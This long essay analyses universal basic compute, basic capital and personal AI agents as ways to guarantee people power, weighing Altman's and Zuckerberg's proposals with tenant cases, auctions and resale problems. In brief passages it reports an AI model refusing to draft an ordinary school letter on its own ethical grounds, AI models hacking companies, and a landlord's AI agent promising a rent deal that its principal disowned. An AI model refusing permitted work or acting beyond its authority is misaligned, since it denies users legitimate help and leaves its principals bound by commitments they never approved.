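# Universal basic compute and personal AI agents as guarantees of power

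## What a guaranteed minimum of power would have to do

Universal basic compute would guarantee every person an allowance or share of the computing capacity that runs artificial intelligence. The best-known version comes from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who suggests in Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* that everybody get a slice of the capacity behind a future model, to use, resell or donate. Related proposals would give everyone a personal AI agent, or a basic AI service somewhat below the best on the market. The worry behind these proposals is about power as well as money. A state could keep paying people an income after machines had taken over most valuable work, but that income would not restore the power people lose when nobody needs their labour and they can no longer strike or threaten to quit.

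Suppose everyone had an AI agent or a share of compute, while a few companies, governments and very rich people had far stronger systems. Ordinary people could certainly get more lessons, translation, advice and entertainment. It is much less clear whether they could turn down a bad offer, resist a landlord who wants to evict them, or keep the guarantee itself once someone powerful wanted to end it. A floor of power, meaning a guaranteed minimum capacity to act, bargain and resist, would have to make at least some of these last three things possible.

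### Compute, tokens and agents

Compute is processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. Providers count and price a model's input and output in tokens, small units of text that are often a word or part of one. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal for its user over many steps, using tools such as a browser, email or a payment account. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds to its definition that an agent can do this with little or no human oversight. Agents use many tokens because they work in a loop of reasoning, tool use and self-correction, and every turn of the loop consumes more of them, as *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) explains. An allowance of compute therefore limits how long an agent can work on its holder's problem and how many agents can work on it at once.

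Frontier systems are the most capable AI systems at a given time, including those their developers have not released. Open-weight models are models whose developers have published the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run them. In mid-2026, open-weight models trailed released proprietary models by roughly three to six months on the most demanding agent benchmarks, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). They presumably trailed the leading companies' unreleased models by more.

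### Income, capital and power

A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Hogg (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wants governments to consider one if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, funded by a tax on AI companies or a higher capital gains tax. Universal basic capital would instead give people rights to a share of the income from capital, for instance through equity in AI companies. Altman has moved in this direction. The commentator Weeks quotes him as believing less in basic income than he once did and favouring collective ownership "in compute or in equities".

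*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) shows how a basic income differs from a share of capital. Adding the same sum to every income leaves the gaps between incomes unchanged, so the effect of a basic income on inequality depends on who pays for it. A fixed sum also matters less and less as the economy grows, unless the law ties it to output or capital income, whereas a share of capital grows automatically with the capital stock. This difference matters a great deal in the paper's scenario of full automation, in which physical capital, including compute and robots, becomes the scarce input and its share of all income tends to 100%, while that of human work tends to zero.

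In that limit, if the state taxes capital at a rate *t* and pays the proceeds out equally, the variance of people's incomes is proportional to (1 − *t*)² times the variance of capital income. A tax of 50% cuts the variance to a quarter. A tax close to 100% brings it close to zero, and giving everyone an equal share of all capital would bring it to zero. Incomes are nearly the same in both cases, but under the tax a small group still owns every data centre and robot. Growiec and colleagues suspect that those owners would try to evade the tax, move capital abroad and lobby for public payments that grow more slowly than their revenue. Until they succeeded, statistics of disposable income would not show the difference in ownership.

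Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, sort the proposals by how much control citizens get over the capital. With a basic income, citizens only elect the people who tax and regulate firms. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state is also a shareholder and collects its dividends wherever the firm moves. With basic capital, people can vote their own shares. The most extreme case is a thought experiment in which each citizen owns a piece of valuable equipment and holds a device that can redirect it, shut it down or destroy it. Citizens could then switch off machines for the same purpose that workers strike now. Trammell and Ho concede that this may sound cartoonish, and they offer it as a limiting case.

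A guaranteed minimum of power overlaps with ownership but is not the same thing. Someone who holds one of three hundred million equal stakes in an AI company may live well on the dividend and still have no say in a dispute with that company. A tenant who has a legal right and a competent agent to pursue it, but no assets, still has some power over what matters most to her that month.

The state could instead hand out cash and let people buy whatever agent they like. Trammell and Ho consider the same alternative for capital and find three possible reasons to provide capital directly: people may save or invest badly, wide ownership may protect others besides the owner, and the state may be able to supply it more cheaply. For agents, protecting others looks like the most promising reason. A landlord who expects most tenants to contest an unjustified rent rise will propose fewer such rises, which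 also helps tenants who never contest anything. Cash also wouldn't help people get a system that nobody sells.

### Contested and uncontested uses

The value of a personal AI agent depends on other people's AI for some uses but not for others. Learning Spanish is an uncontested use, because a person's lessons are just as good if a millionaire across town has a far better tutor. Disputing an eviction is a contested use, because the outcome depends a good deal on what the landlord brings to the case. A tenant who would have won with her agent last year may lose with it this year because the landlord has bought a better one.

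There is already some anecdotal evidence from eviction and rent disputes. Josh Marcus reports in *The Independent* that Lynn White of Long Beach, California, fell behind on payments for her mobile home. By her account, a court-appointed lawyer lost her first case. She represented herself on appeal, used ChatGPT and Perplexity to scrutinise the judge's decisions and research case law, and got the eviction overturned. *Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a London tenant named David who faced a rent rise of about $24 a month on a one-bedroom flat. He looked up comparable flats, had an AI model draft the paperwork, and took the matter to a tribunal, which cut his rent by about $279 a month.

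An AI agent can only help people assert rights they already have. InternetUA's *Чоловік використав ШІ для оскарження виселення, але той вигадав судові цитати* (2026) describes Samuel Robinson's appeal against eviction in Tennessee. The appeal contained invented quotations, which the court attributed to AI, and relied on a model tenancy law that Tennessee never adopted. A better AI model might have avoided both mistakes, but it probably would not have saved his home, because a local legal aid lawyer thought he had no defence once he fell into arrears.

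The London case also shows that even in a contested use, part of an agent's benefit may not depend on the other side's AI. Since May 2026, tenants in England have been able to challenge any rent increase before a tribunal without paying the increase while they wait. In *Why the Government's flagship rent policy won't survive contact with AI*, Loosemore (2026) calculates that a typical tenant gains about £190 by applying, even with a weak case. The average rent is around £1,500 a month and rises by 4% a year, and a decision takes more than four months, so the tenant avoids about £240 in higher rent for a £47 fee. Yet only about 0.1% apply, according to a rough estimate Loosemore got from the AI model Claude, and he blames the hassle of forms and evidence. An agent that removes this hassle helps its user however good the landlord's AI is, because the relative strength of the two sides matters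 only after the application is in.

Much of what enthusiasts expect from agents is mixed in this way. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, imagine agents that compare prices, challenge unfair charges, negotiate terms, make it easier to switch provider and coordinate complaints among users with the same grievance. They think such agents could shift the balance of power between individuals and the firms that set the terms of most online dealings. Many people now do none of these things, and they may gain a lot from having an agent do them. But we can't tell from cases like David's how much of that gain would remain once the firms respond with agents of their own.

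### Availability, quality and quantity

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin et al., 2026) gives the most careful account so far of how people's agents can differ. It defines agentic inequality as the disparities in power and outcomes that may come from unequal access to agents and from differences in their quality and number.

An agent is available to a person only if two conditions are met. First, somebody must offer it in that person's country, the law must permit it and the infrastructure must be able to run it. Second, the person must be able to use it, which depends on price, language and digital skill. A programme that mails everyone a login meets only the first condition.

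Quality covers the agent's core intelligence, speed, reliability, ability to use tools, and disposition. Sharp and colleagues use "disposition" to mean behavioural tendencies such as aggressiveness, which may help in a negotiation and hurt in customer service. They expect intelligence and tool use to matter most for inequality, because tool use determines whether an agent can act or only advise. For example, a highly intelligent agent that cannot log in to the tribunal's website can only advise its user.

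Quantity is the number of agents someone can run. Several middling agents can sometimes outperform a single better one, especially if they use different models, prompts or tools, but near-identical copies soon duplicate each other's output. Quantity is easy to buy, which is a problem for a person with only one agent. A company with ten thousand flats can assign an agent to every tenancy to watch for late payments around the clock.

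Sharp and colleagues argue that agents are better understood as delegates than as tools, which would make this inequality different from older digital divides. A tool makes its user faster, but the user's own hours still limit what they can achieve. Someone with many agents is in the position of an employer directing a workforce, and is limited by the budget for tokens instead. When agents bid and negotiate for both sides, the outcome may also come to depend on whose agents are better rather than on the two people's choices. This is a framework and a forecast, and Sharp and colleagues themselves describe automated negotiation and large-scale delegation as largely unmeasured.

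One possible remedy is "universal basic agency", which would entitle everyone to agents good enough to be of real use, even if other people had better ones or more of them. The test is whether each person is able to do enough, whereas a standard of equality would compare what people have. This test works well for uncontested uses such as language tutoring, because one can decide what a good tutor must be able to do without looking at anyone else's. It is harder to apply to contested uses, where how much is enough depends on what the other side has and may rise every few months.

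### Three tests

Whether a guarantee gives people power depends on what happens when a stronger party wants something from them. The mildest case is a bargain, where what matters is the outside option, meaning what a party gets if it walks away. Suppose a tenant pays £1,500 a month and could have a comparable flat for the equivalent of £1,540, including the expense and trouble of moving. Her landlord can raise the rent to £1,540 at most. If an agent finds her a better alternative and handles the move, reducing that figure to £1,510, the limit falls by £30 before anyone has negotiated. A better negotiator may still take most of the gains available within the limit, but a good outside option protects even a poor negotiator, provided she understands what it is worth. One test is therefore whether the guarantee improves what a person gets by walking away. This is harder than the example suggests,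 because agents do not add to the supply of flats, and if every tenant's agent searches equally well, they all find the same few vacancies.

Often the stronger party imposes a harm without offering any bargain the person could refuse. It evicts, defrauds or spies on her, or closes her account, and the guarantee would have to stop it. An agent depends heavily on institutions to do this. David's agent-drafted paperwork worked because a tribunal could order his landlord to charge less. Laura Mack of North Carolina had an email from her landlord agreeing that she could pay $4,000 of overdue rent by the end of November, but days later she received an eviction notice. The landlord's AI agent had written the email, and the landlord disowned it, according to Landymore (2026), in *Landlord’s AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman*. Mack has gone to court to reverse the eviction and is living in a hotel in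 the meantime. An excellent agent of her own might have obtained the same promise sooner, but she would still have needed somebody to enforce it.

Finally, the guarantee would have to survive the stronger party's wish to end it. Trammell and Ho describe a pessimistic view, in which democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution perhaps because elites needed literate, urban workers, who could also organise and strike. Once nobody needs the workers, support for them depends on the goodwill of those who own the machines. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, since nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to the elderly, the disabled and the destitute, whose labour is not highly valued. These transfers are some evidence against the pessimistic view, but pensioners today live among voters who work and expect to become pensioners themselves,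 so the precedent is less reassuring for a society in which hardly anyone works.

A guarantee can end without being abolished. A payment can lag behind growth, a provider can change a hosted agent overnight, and a right can become awkward for a government once everyone starts to use it. Loosemore expects the English rent tribunal to be overwhelmed if many people use it, because he estimates that each decision costs the taxpayer around £1,000, which is tolerable only while almost nobody applies. The government has already announced that it will move these decisions to another body to speed them up.

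A guarantee that fails all three tests gives its holder only consumption, though that may still be worth having. Most real proposals will do better on one test than on another. An open-weight model on a person's own computer is hard to take away, but it may lose most contests against a frontier system. An agent hosted by a leading company could win many of those contests, but only while the company chooses to offer it.

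## The case for giving everyone a share of compute

Since 2021, Sam Altman has proposed at least five versions of his idea for sharing the gains from AI, and people would receive something different in each. Only the earliest included tax rates and an estimate of the payout, and it did not mention compute.

### Altman's proposals from 2021 to 2026

In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) predicted that AI would push the price of many kinds of labour towards zero, and concluded that governments should tax capital instead of labour. His American Equity Fund would take 2.5% of the market value of every large company each year, payable in shares, and 2.5% of the value of all privately held land, payable in dollars. Every adult citizen would receive shares and dollars from the fund each year. Altman valued US companies at about $50 trillion and land at about $30 trillion, assumed that both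 would double within a decade, and subtracted 15% because the tax would lower their value. That leaves $136 trillion, and 2.5% of it divided among 250 million adults is roughly $13,500 each a year.

Owning the shares could matter more than the money they are worth. Companies that hand over 2.5% of their value in new shares every year will have transferred about 22% of their equity after ten years and about 40% after twenty. This would greatly change who owns American business if citizens kept the shares. If they sold, they would have the money, but most of the shares would return to people who already own stock.

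GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022) records a seminar at which Ben Garfinkel asked Altman why he wanted to distribute ownership and not just income. William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, answered that the choice would make little difference in the short run, although over ten or twenty years people would probably save more if they received shares. Altman's answer was mostly about attitudes. He argued that someone who is given $3,000 resents it when Amazon's owners get richer, but someone who is given a share of Amazon is pleased. This is a reasonable argument that distributing shares would build political support for growth, but it has little to do with power. When asked about giving citizens direct control over policy, Altman said that both distributed ownership and distributed decision-making were needed.

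Compute came into the proposal in May 2024. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* transcribes a passage from the All-In podcast in which Altman said that money would solve some but not all of people's problems, and wondered about "universal basic compute". People would hold a tradable slice of GPT-7, a model then three generations away, and might donate it to cancer research. He described the slice as owning part of "the productivity" rather than as dollars. TechSpot noted that he gave no further detail.

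Altman was more tentative in his February 2025 essay "Three Observations". In a passage included in a podcast transcript on Coconote, he worried that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up". He was open to giving everyone on earth a "compute budget", but thought that driving down the cost of intelligence might work just as well. The two remedies would affect inequality very differently. If AI becomes ten times cheaper, a tenant can afford ten times as much of it, but so can her landlord. A compute budget gives the tenant something that the landlord doesn't get more of just by being rich.

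That July he told the comedian Theo Von that he preferred "universal basic wealth" to monthly cheques. According to Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*, Altman called it a "crazy idea" to divide part of the world's AI capacity equally among everyone on earth, who could use their tokens, sell them or pool them. Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything* quotes his figure of one trillion tokens each. At $2 per million tokens, that allowance would cost $2 million a person, or $16 quadrillion for eight billion people, more than a hundred times the world's annual output. He must have meant the number as an illustration or expected tokens to become far cheaper.

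Altman's turn from basic income to collective ownership came in an interview with The Atlantic in April 2026. He had earlier helped to fund a $14 million study of basic income, as JBizNews' *Sam Altman Put $14M Into Studying Universal Basic Income* recounts. A fixed payment might be useful, he said in a passage that AI Digest's *Sam Altman No Longer Believes In Universal Basic Income* reproduces, but it would not give people the "shared upside" they will need as income shifts from labour to capital. OpenAI published a policy paper the same month. Its most radical proposal, according to Fortune (2026), is a national wealth fund that AI companies would help to seed and that would invest across the AI economy and pay the returns to citizens. In substance this is closer to the equity fund of 2021 than to a slice of GPT-7. (OpenAI's "Right to AI" concerns access to a basic service and not ownership.)

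### Why compute might be worth owning

The economic case rests on scarcity. In the full-automation scenario of Growiec and colleagues, nearly all income ends up going to physical capital such as chips and robots. AI software's share of income falls towards zero because it spreads almost instantly to any hardware that can run it. A person who owns a share of the world's computing capacity would then own part of the one input whose value keeps pace with the economy, much as a family with land did in an agrarian society. According to Business Insider, Altman similarly reasons that once AI is part of most of what people do, a unit of a large model may be worth more than money.

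People who hold compute can also decide what it is used for. Suppose 50,000 people have a relative with the same rare disease, and each donates an allowance of 10 million tokens a month to research on it. The researchers get 500 billion tokens a month, worth $1 million at $2 per million tokens, without having to persuade a company or a grant committee that the disease matters. Tenants of one large landlord could pool their tokens in the same way. People could also pool cash, but they would probably give away an unused allowance more readily than money they could spend on food.

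### What exactly people would receive

"A slice of GPT-7's compute" could mean time on the machines or output from the model, measured in tokens. With machine time, a holder can run any model whose parameters she can get, but she needs the skill to do it or a service that does it for her. Tokens from a particular model can be used immediately, but the company that runs the model decides how fast it runs, what it refuses to do and when to retire it. Tokens are also a poor unit of account, because a token from a large model can cost many times as much as one from a small model. If Growiec and colleagues are right that hardware is the scarce resource, machine time is the better thing to own.

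The allowance could be a fixed amount, such as 10 million tokens a month, or a fixed share of total capacity, in which case it would grow as capacity grows. Whoever designs it must also decide who issues it.

A company could start giving out compute immediately. The free version of ChatGPT already resembles a small allowance, except that users have no right to it and can't sell what they don't use. But the company would also gain a great deal. One commenter on Slashdot compared Altman's interest in universal basic compute with the farm lobby's interest in welfare programmes that get people to buy its products. Weeks fears that private schemes would replace democratic citizenship with dependence on corporations. The issuer would also face the practical difficulty of making sure that nobody collects twice. Worldcoin, another of Altman's projects, scans people's irises to identify them before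 giving them digital currency, and TechSpot reports that Spain, France and Portugal temporarily banned it over privacy. TechSpot expects a compute scheme under OpenAI's control to meet similar scrutiny.

A state would first have to obtain the compute. It could require data centres to hand over, say, 5% of their machine time, which would in effect be a tax on computing hardware. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, advise against relying on such taxes early on because they discourage investment in the hardware. They consider these taxes more suitable for a later stage, when autonomous AI systems produce most value and use much of it for purposes other than human consumption.

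Most American proposals would have the state take equity instead. Scott Stanford, in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches*, notes that Senator Bernie Sanders wants every major AI lab to put half its stock into a sovereign wealth fund, and that Altman has discussed giving up a stake in OpenAI. Stanford objects that all these plans leave the equity with the government. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms*, describes a legislative proposal in which seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund. It would pay out 5% of its value each year, partly to individuals and partly for purposes such as health care, education and housing. Citizens would get no shares or compute of their own under this plan, and what they received from the fund would depend on political decisions.

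### Whether a tradable allowance is just cash

An economist might object to universal basic compute on the grounds that anything people can freely sell is only an awkward form of money. Suppose the allowance is 10 million tokens a month and the market price is $2 per million. Someone who wants 15 million tokens uses her allowance and pays $10 for another 5 million, instead of $30 for all 15 million. Someone who wants only 2 million saves $4 and sells the remaining 8 million for $16. Both are $20 better off, as if they had received $20 in cash. In practice the second person would do a little worse, because brokers would take a margin. If they buy tokens at $1.50 per million and sell them at $2, her allowance is worth only $16 to her.

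The equivalence breaks down when the price changes and the cash payment does not:

| Price per million tokens | Value of 10 million tokens | What $20 in cash buys |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | $40 | 5 million tokens |
| $2 | $20 | 10 million tokens |
| $0.20 | $2 | 100 million tokens |

If the price of compute doubles, an allowance of 10 million tokens that was worth $20 becomes worth $40, while $20 in cash buys half as many tokens as before. Advocates of compute have this case in mind, and it may well happen if hardware becomes the bottleneck. So far, though, prices have fallen. Willison quotes Altman's estimate, from "Three Observations", that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. After one such year, the allowance would be worth $2, while $20 in cash would buy 100 million tokens of the same quality. A fixed token allowance therefore insures against compute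 becoming more expensive, but over the past few years its holder would have done better with cash.

A government could provide the same insurance by tying the cash payment to the price of tokens and sending $40 when the price doubles. The remaining advantage of compute is then political, because an allowance in tokens adjusts by itself, whereas an indexed payment depends on officials to keep measuring the price honestly and on legislators to keep paying.

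The case for giving people compute instead of cash is stronger when something other than price limits access. In wartime Britain, shoppers needed coupons as well as money to buy butter, and they couldn't legally get more by paying extra. Similarly, an AI provider might commit all its capacity to large customers under long contracts, offer its best model only to selected partners, or need a government licence for each user. In any of these cases, $20 would not buy access, and a legal right to 10 million tokens could be worth far more than their list price.

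But this reply works only for some designs. The right has to cover the restricted system, because tokens for last year's public model do not give anyone access to this year's private one. Companies and governments may also have serious reasons for the restriction, such as the risk that someone will use the model to attack computer networks, and they are unlikely to lift it for three hundred million people with an allowance. If they did agree, they would have to forbid resale, since otherwise the people they meant to keep out could buy access. The best argument against simply handing out cash therefore supports an allowance that people cannot sell, whereas Altman's 2024 and 2025 versions let them sell it.

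### Buying up the shares

A person who sells her January allowance of tokens gets another in February, but if she sells the right to all future allowances, she has the money and no guarantee. An allowance worth $20 a month is worth $2,400 today to an investor who wants a 10% return, and many people with urgent debts would accept $1,000. A buyer who found a million such people could pay $1 billion once and receive 10 trillion tokens every month. Each sale might make sense for the seller, but together the sales would defeat the purpose of spreading compute widely.

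Russia's voucher privatisation is the best-known example of what can happen when a government gives everyone an asset they can sell. From October 1992, nearly every one of about 148 million citizens received a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles, to be exchanged for shares in state enterprises by mid-1994. People could bid at auctions, hand the voucher to an investment fund or sell it for cash, and a great many sold. Prices rose about 26-fold in 1992, which destroyed most people's savings, and hardly anyone could judge what a stake in a steelworks was worth. Vouchers mostly traded at between $5 and $20, so even at the upper price all of them together were worth only about $3 billion. More than 600 voucher funds collected tens of millions of vouchers, and many paid their investors little or nothing.

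Insiders did much better. In most firms, managers and workers chose an option that let them buy 51% of the shares on easy terms. After privatisation they held roughly two-thirds on average, and managers were usually in control. The programme privatised some 15,000 medium-sized and large firms in under two years, which was its main aim, but it did not turn the public into shareholders with any influence over those firms.

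The vouchers did not cause everything that followed. Many of the largest Russian fortunes came from the loans-for-shares deals of 1995, in which a few banks acquired oil and metal companies cheaply, and those deals had nothing to do with citizens selling vouchers. A compute allowance would also be safer than a voucher because people would receive it repeatedly and because tokens have a posted price, so a holder can see whether a broker is cheating her on this month's allowance. But she would find it about as hard to value thirty years of compute as Russians found it to value a steelworks.

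Altman saw this danger in 2021. He wanted the law to stop people from selling, pledging or borrowing against their future distributions, because otherwise the fund would not "really solve the problem" of distributing wealth over time. That rule would still let people sell this month's tokens, so his later remarks about resale need not contradict it. But the rule would be hard to enforce. A broker could pay someone $15 a month for her login and use up the allowance in her name, and a million such accounts would look much like a million customers. To catch the broker, the issuer would have to examine who uses each account and what they run on it. Harvey reports that Altman said in the interview with Von that he was "very afraid" of the surveillance that AI will make possible.

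A partial solution is to let people exchange their allowances but not sell them for money. Growiec and colleagues mention a precedent in John Roemer's 1994 design for a market-socialist economy with coupons and mutual funds. Citizens could use coupons to buy shares and could switch between companies, but they could not turn coupons or shares into cash, so the rich could not buy them out. A similar rule for compute would still let the families in the rare-disease example pool their tokens. It would not help someone who needs rent money more than tokens, and she would have good reason to look for a broker who would buy her tokens for cash despite the rule.

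### Universal basic capital

Korinek and Lockwood use "universal basic capital" to mean widely held equity in AI companies. They call it a private mechanism, in contrast to a public one such as a sovereign wealth fund, and recommend putting it in place before labour loses most of its value. Their main argument is that equity works as insurance. The shares pay well if AI transforms the economy, just as wages and the taxes on them shrink, and pay modestly if AI stalls and people still have their wages. Early ownership also spares the government the harder task of taxing capital later. In their model, an unexpected one-off levy on existing capital does less damage than a continuing tax on its ordinary returns, but no government can credibly promise investors not to repeat the levy.

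In their survey, Growiec and colleagues also favour universal basic capital, the only policy they compare that directly changes who owns the capital. A tax on tokens does the least good because it falls on software, whose share of income is shrinking. They also consider a plan by Larsen and colleagues for governments to cap the production of compute and robots, auction permits to build them and pay the revenue to citizens. The permits would be harder to evade than a tax because companies would have to buy them before building anything, but a small group would still own all the machines.

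These results come from a deliberately simple framework that makes no numerical predictions, and they hold only if people cannot transfer or accumulate their holdings. Otherwise, Growiec and colleagues say, the effect on inequality "would collapse". Universal basic capital therefore has the same resale problem as universal basic compute.

The two proposals differ in what they protect people against. Equity in AI companies is a claim on their profits. If competition drives down the price of AI services while chips stay scarce, a company that rents its chips may earn little. The gains would then go to whoever owns the data centres, so a fund meant to insure people should own those as well. OpenAI's proposed fund might, since it would hold diversified assets across the AI economy. But it would pay its returns in money, and the companies would still decide what the machines do.

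## The case for giving everyone a personal agent

A personal agent might help someone in a dispute with a landlord or a bank, while shares in an AI company or a data centre would not. The most ambitious case for giving everyone an agent is *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published on 10 August 2026. He promises everyone an "exceptionally capable personal agent" that works day and night on its user's health, career, finances and household. He also argues that distributing these agents widely is the best way to make AI safe, because people who have them can check one another, companies and governments.

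### From personal empowerment to a balance of power

Zuckerberg made a simpler case a year earlier in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated 30 July 2025. He argued that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, would help people pursue their own aspirations, which he considered the source of all past progress. By contrast, he thought others in the industry wanted AI to automate all valuable work and leave humanity on "a dole of its output". He discussed safety only as a separate problem that called for rigour and for care about which models Meta released openly.

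By the summer of 2026, Zuckerberg was arguing that distribution would solve the safety problem. He made nearly the same argument in The Wall Street Journal about two weeks before the essay, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg's vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*. He had also become bolder about open-source AI, and now thinks restricting it would be a mistake.

Zuckerberg argues in the essay that people make different trade-offs on important issues, and that no technical method can align one system with opposing interests. A single superintelligence would therefore have to put some people's values ahead of others', and could not be benevolent to everyone however well its developers built it. He also cites the experience of democracies and markets, in which people and institutions with competing interests keep each other in check. If a few individuals, companies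 or governments held all the power of superintelligence, or if AI itself held it, nobody could check them. He concludes that safety requires distributing superintelligence so broadly that the balance of power favours individuals, and he thinks the most dangerous course is for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

Zuckerberg also wants developers to redefine alignment so that an agent shares its user's goals and values rather than its developer's, within legal and safety limits. His example is a leading model that refused to help draft a letter to prospective parents at a school because it considered standardised testing unethical. An agent like that would be a poor advocate for anyone whose lawful aims its developer disliked. But Zuckerberg also claims that developers will have solved alignment with individuals' interests once billions of people use and scrutinise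 personal agents. Jeremy Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, answers that billions of people used Facebook too, and that adoption shows only that people use a product. Daly, a consultant who helps companies adopt AI, also complains that Zuckerberg never defines superintelligence or explains how anyone could tell that Meta had built it.

People's values do conflict, which is a good reason not to let one system decide for everyone, but this does not show that private agents are the best alternative. Legislatures and courts also exist to settle such conflicts, and Daly lists several ways to limit concentrated power without a central AI, including independent audits, liability for harm, regulation of high-risk uses and publicly funded research.

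Zuckerberg's claim that competing interests check each other also holds only if the competitors are roughly matched, a condition he does not state. A corner shop competes with Walmart but does little to check its power. Three hundred million people with an agent each would have to act together to restrain a company that none of them could hurt alone, and he does not explain how they would.

Zuckerberg also does not want everyone to be equally powerful. He thinks those who defend society against criminals and terrorists must always have more compute, and sometimes more advanced models. He wants leading labs to give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it can fix weaknesses in critical systems before the public gets access. This may be sensible, but it gives an advantage to the government, whose possible tyranny he warns about elsewhere in the essay. He makes an exception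 for the labs too, because he thinks any lab that does not let its AI work on improving itself will fall behind.

Others doubt that people could control such systems at all, in which case giving them out would not empower anybody. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, quote Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. He pointed out that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times.

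### The lawyer, the hacker and the business

Zuckerberg supports his conclusion with three thought experiments. In each, he first imagines that one person or business has superintelligence, and then that everyone has it. He does not consider a world in which everyone has some superintelligence and a few have much more.

If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when wrong on the merits. If everyone had one, Zuckerberg expects justice to be fairer and more efficient than it is today. With equal lawyers, the merits would probably decide more cases, although a rich party could still afford to wait longer and might still hold the crucial documents. Daly is less hopeful because courts have crowded dockets and strict procedures, and AI lawyers on both sides could overwhelm them with motions and demands for evidence. He argues that giving both sides these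 lawyers would make litigation more expensive without changing who wins.

A simple model shows when each of them would be right. Suppose the merits are even and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total legal effort in the case. A tenant who puts in 1 unit of effort against her landlord's 3 then wins 25% of the time. AI could change this in several ways:

| Effect of AI | Tenant's effort | Landlord's effort | Tenant's chance |
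|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Multiplies each side's effort by ten | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Adds 10 units to each side | 11 | 13 | 46% |
| Adds 10 units to the tenant's side and 100 to the landlord's | 11 | 103 | 10% |

If AI multiplies what each side already has, the tenant's chance of winning stays at 25% and the judge has ten times as much to read, as Daly fears. If it gives both sides the same help, the old difference between them nearly disappears, as Zuckerberg hopes. If both sides have AI but the landlord's is much better, the tenant does worse than before anyone had it. In real cases, though, a judge may see at once who is right, and beyond some point further argument adds little, which limits what the landlord can gain from a better system.

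In the cybersecurity example, one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost any system. Zuckerberg expects that if everyone had the same capability, they would use it to repair their systems, and computers would become more secure than they are now. He points to widely used open-source software, which he considers safer because more people look for its weaknesses, and he hopes that AI will eventually make most of the world's code verifiably secure. This is plausible if everyone's AI is equally capable, since owners can search their own computers for weaknesses before attackers do. Daly objects that attackers choose the time and the target, while defenders have to protect everything all the time. An attacker with a better AI may find a weakness that the defender's AI has missed, and one weakness can be enough to break in.

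But people can share a defence against hackers, unlike a victory in court. A phone is secure mostly because its manufacturer repairs flaws for all its customers at once, so its owner may gain more if the manufacturer has a frontier system than if she has one herself. This fits Zuckerberg's wish to give defenders more compute than everyone else, but it means that his cybersecurity example supports deliberate inequality at least as much as it supports a personal agent for everyone.

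The last example is a business that has superintelligence when no other business does, and so outcompetes them all. Zuckerberg expects that if everyone had it, there would be more new products and a more dynamic economy. Equally capable systems would remove one advantage of large firms, but those firms would keep their capital, brands and existing customers, which might matter even more once everybody's ideas and software were equally good.

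If a few firms had better systems than the rest, the effect on their competitors would depend on the industry. A baker with a free agent could still do well near a supermarket with a far better one, because people like fresh bread close to home. But a small firm selling software worldwide competes for the same customers as the market leader, so a slightly worse product may hardly sell at all. Zuckerberg reasons similarly that people always want the most advanced AI models, so "maintaining even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". If two months are worth that much to an AI lab, the advantage of a superior paid agent over a free one could be worth a great deal to a business.

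### A free version and an auction

Zuckerberg's examples are much more persuasive if everyone's system is equally good, though he never says outright that it must be. The access he offers is unequal. Meta will provide free versions for billions of people, and those who want more compute will pay for it through a "dynamic auction mechanism". He doesn't describe the auction's rules, but he expects it to give everyone the lowest possible price while directing capacity to whatever people "collectively find most valuable".

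Daly objects that auctions give things to whoever pays the most. Suppose 100 hours of agent time are for sale one evening. A property company bids $20 an hour for all of them, to search its leases for rents it could raise. Twenty tenants facing eviction want five hours each, but can afford only $8 an hour. The company gets all 100 hours, and in some auctions it would pay only $8 an hour, because the highest losing bid sets the price. The tenants have only the free version of their agents, although they may need the extra time far more.

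An auction has advantages over a fixed price. The price falls when demand is low, so someone whose agent can wait until three in the morning may pay very little for computing time that would otherwise go unused. An auction would also reflect people's needs much better if everyone bid with an equal allotment of credits instead of money, though Zuckerberg does not propose anything like this. A tenant could then spend most of her credits on fighting her eviction, while a neighbour without any disputes spent his on something else. A compute allowance like the one Altman describes could serve as those credits, as long as rich bidders could not buy other people's.

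Zuckerberg might answer that the auction will matter little once intelligence is abundant. Daly thinks abundance would leave nothing to auction, but that if intelligence stays scarce, the wealthy will get more of it. Zuckerberg assumes scarcity when he discusses jobs. He argues that compute will always be finite however intelligent AI becomes, so it will make more sense to use it for valuable inventions than for automating existing work. Daly replies that Meta does not control which of these uses prevails, and that employers can outbid workers in an auction because they have far more capital.

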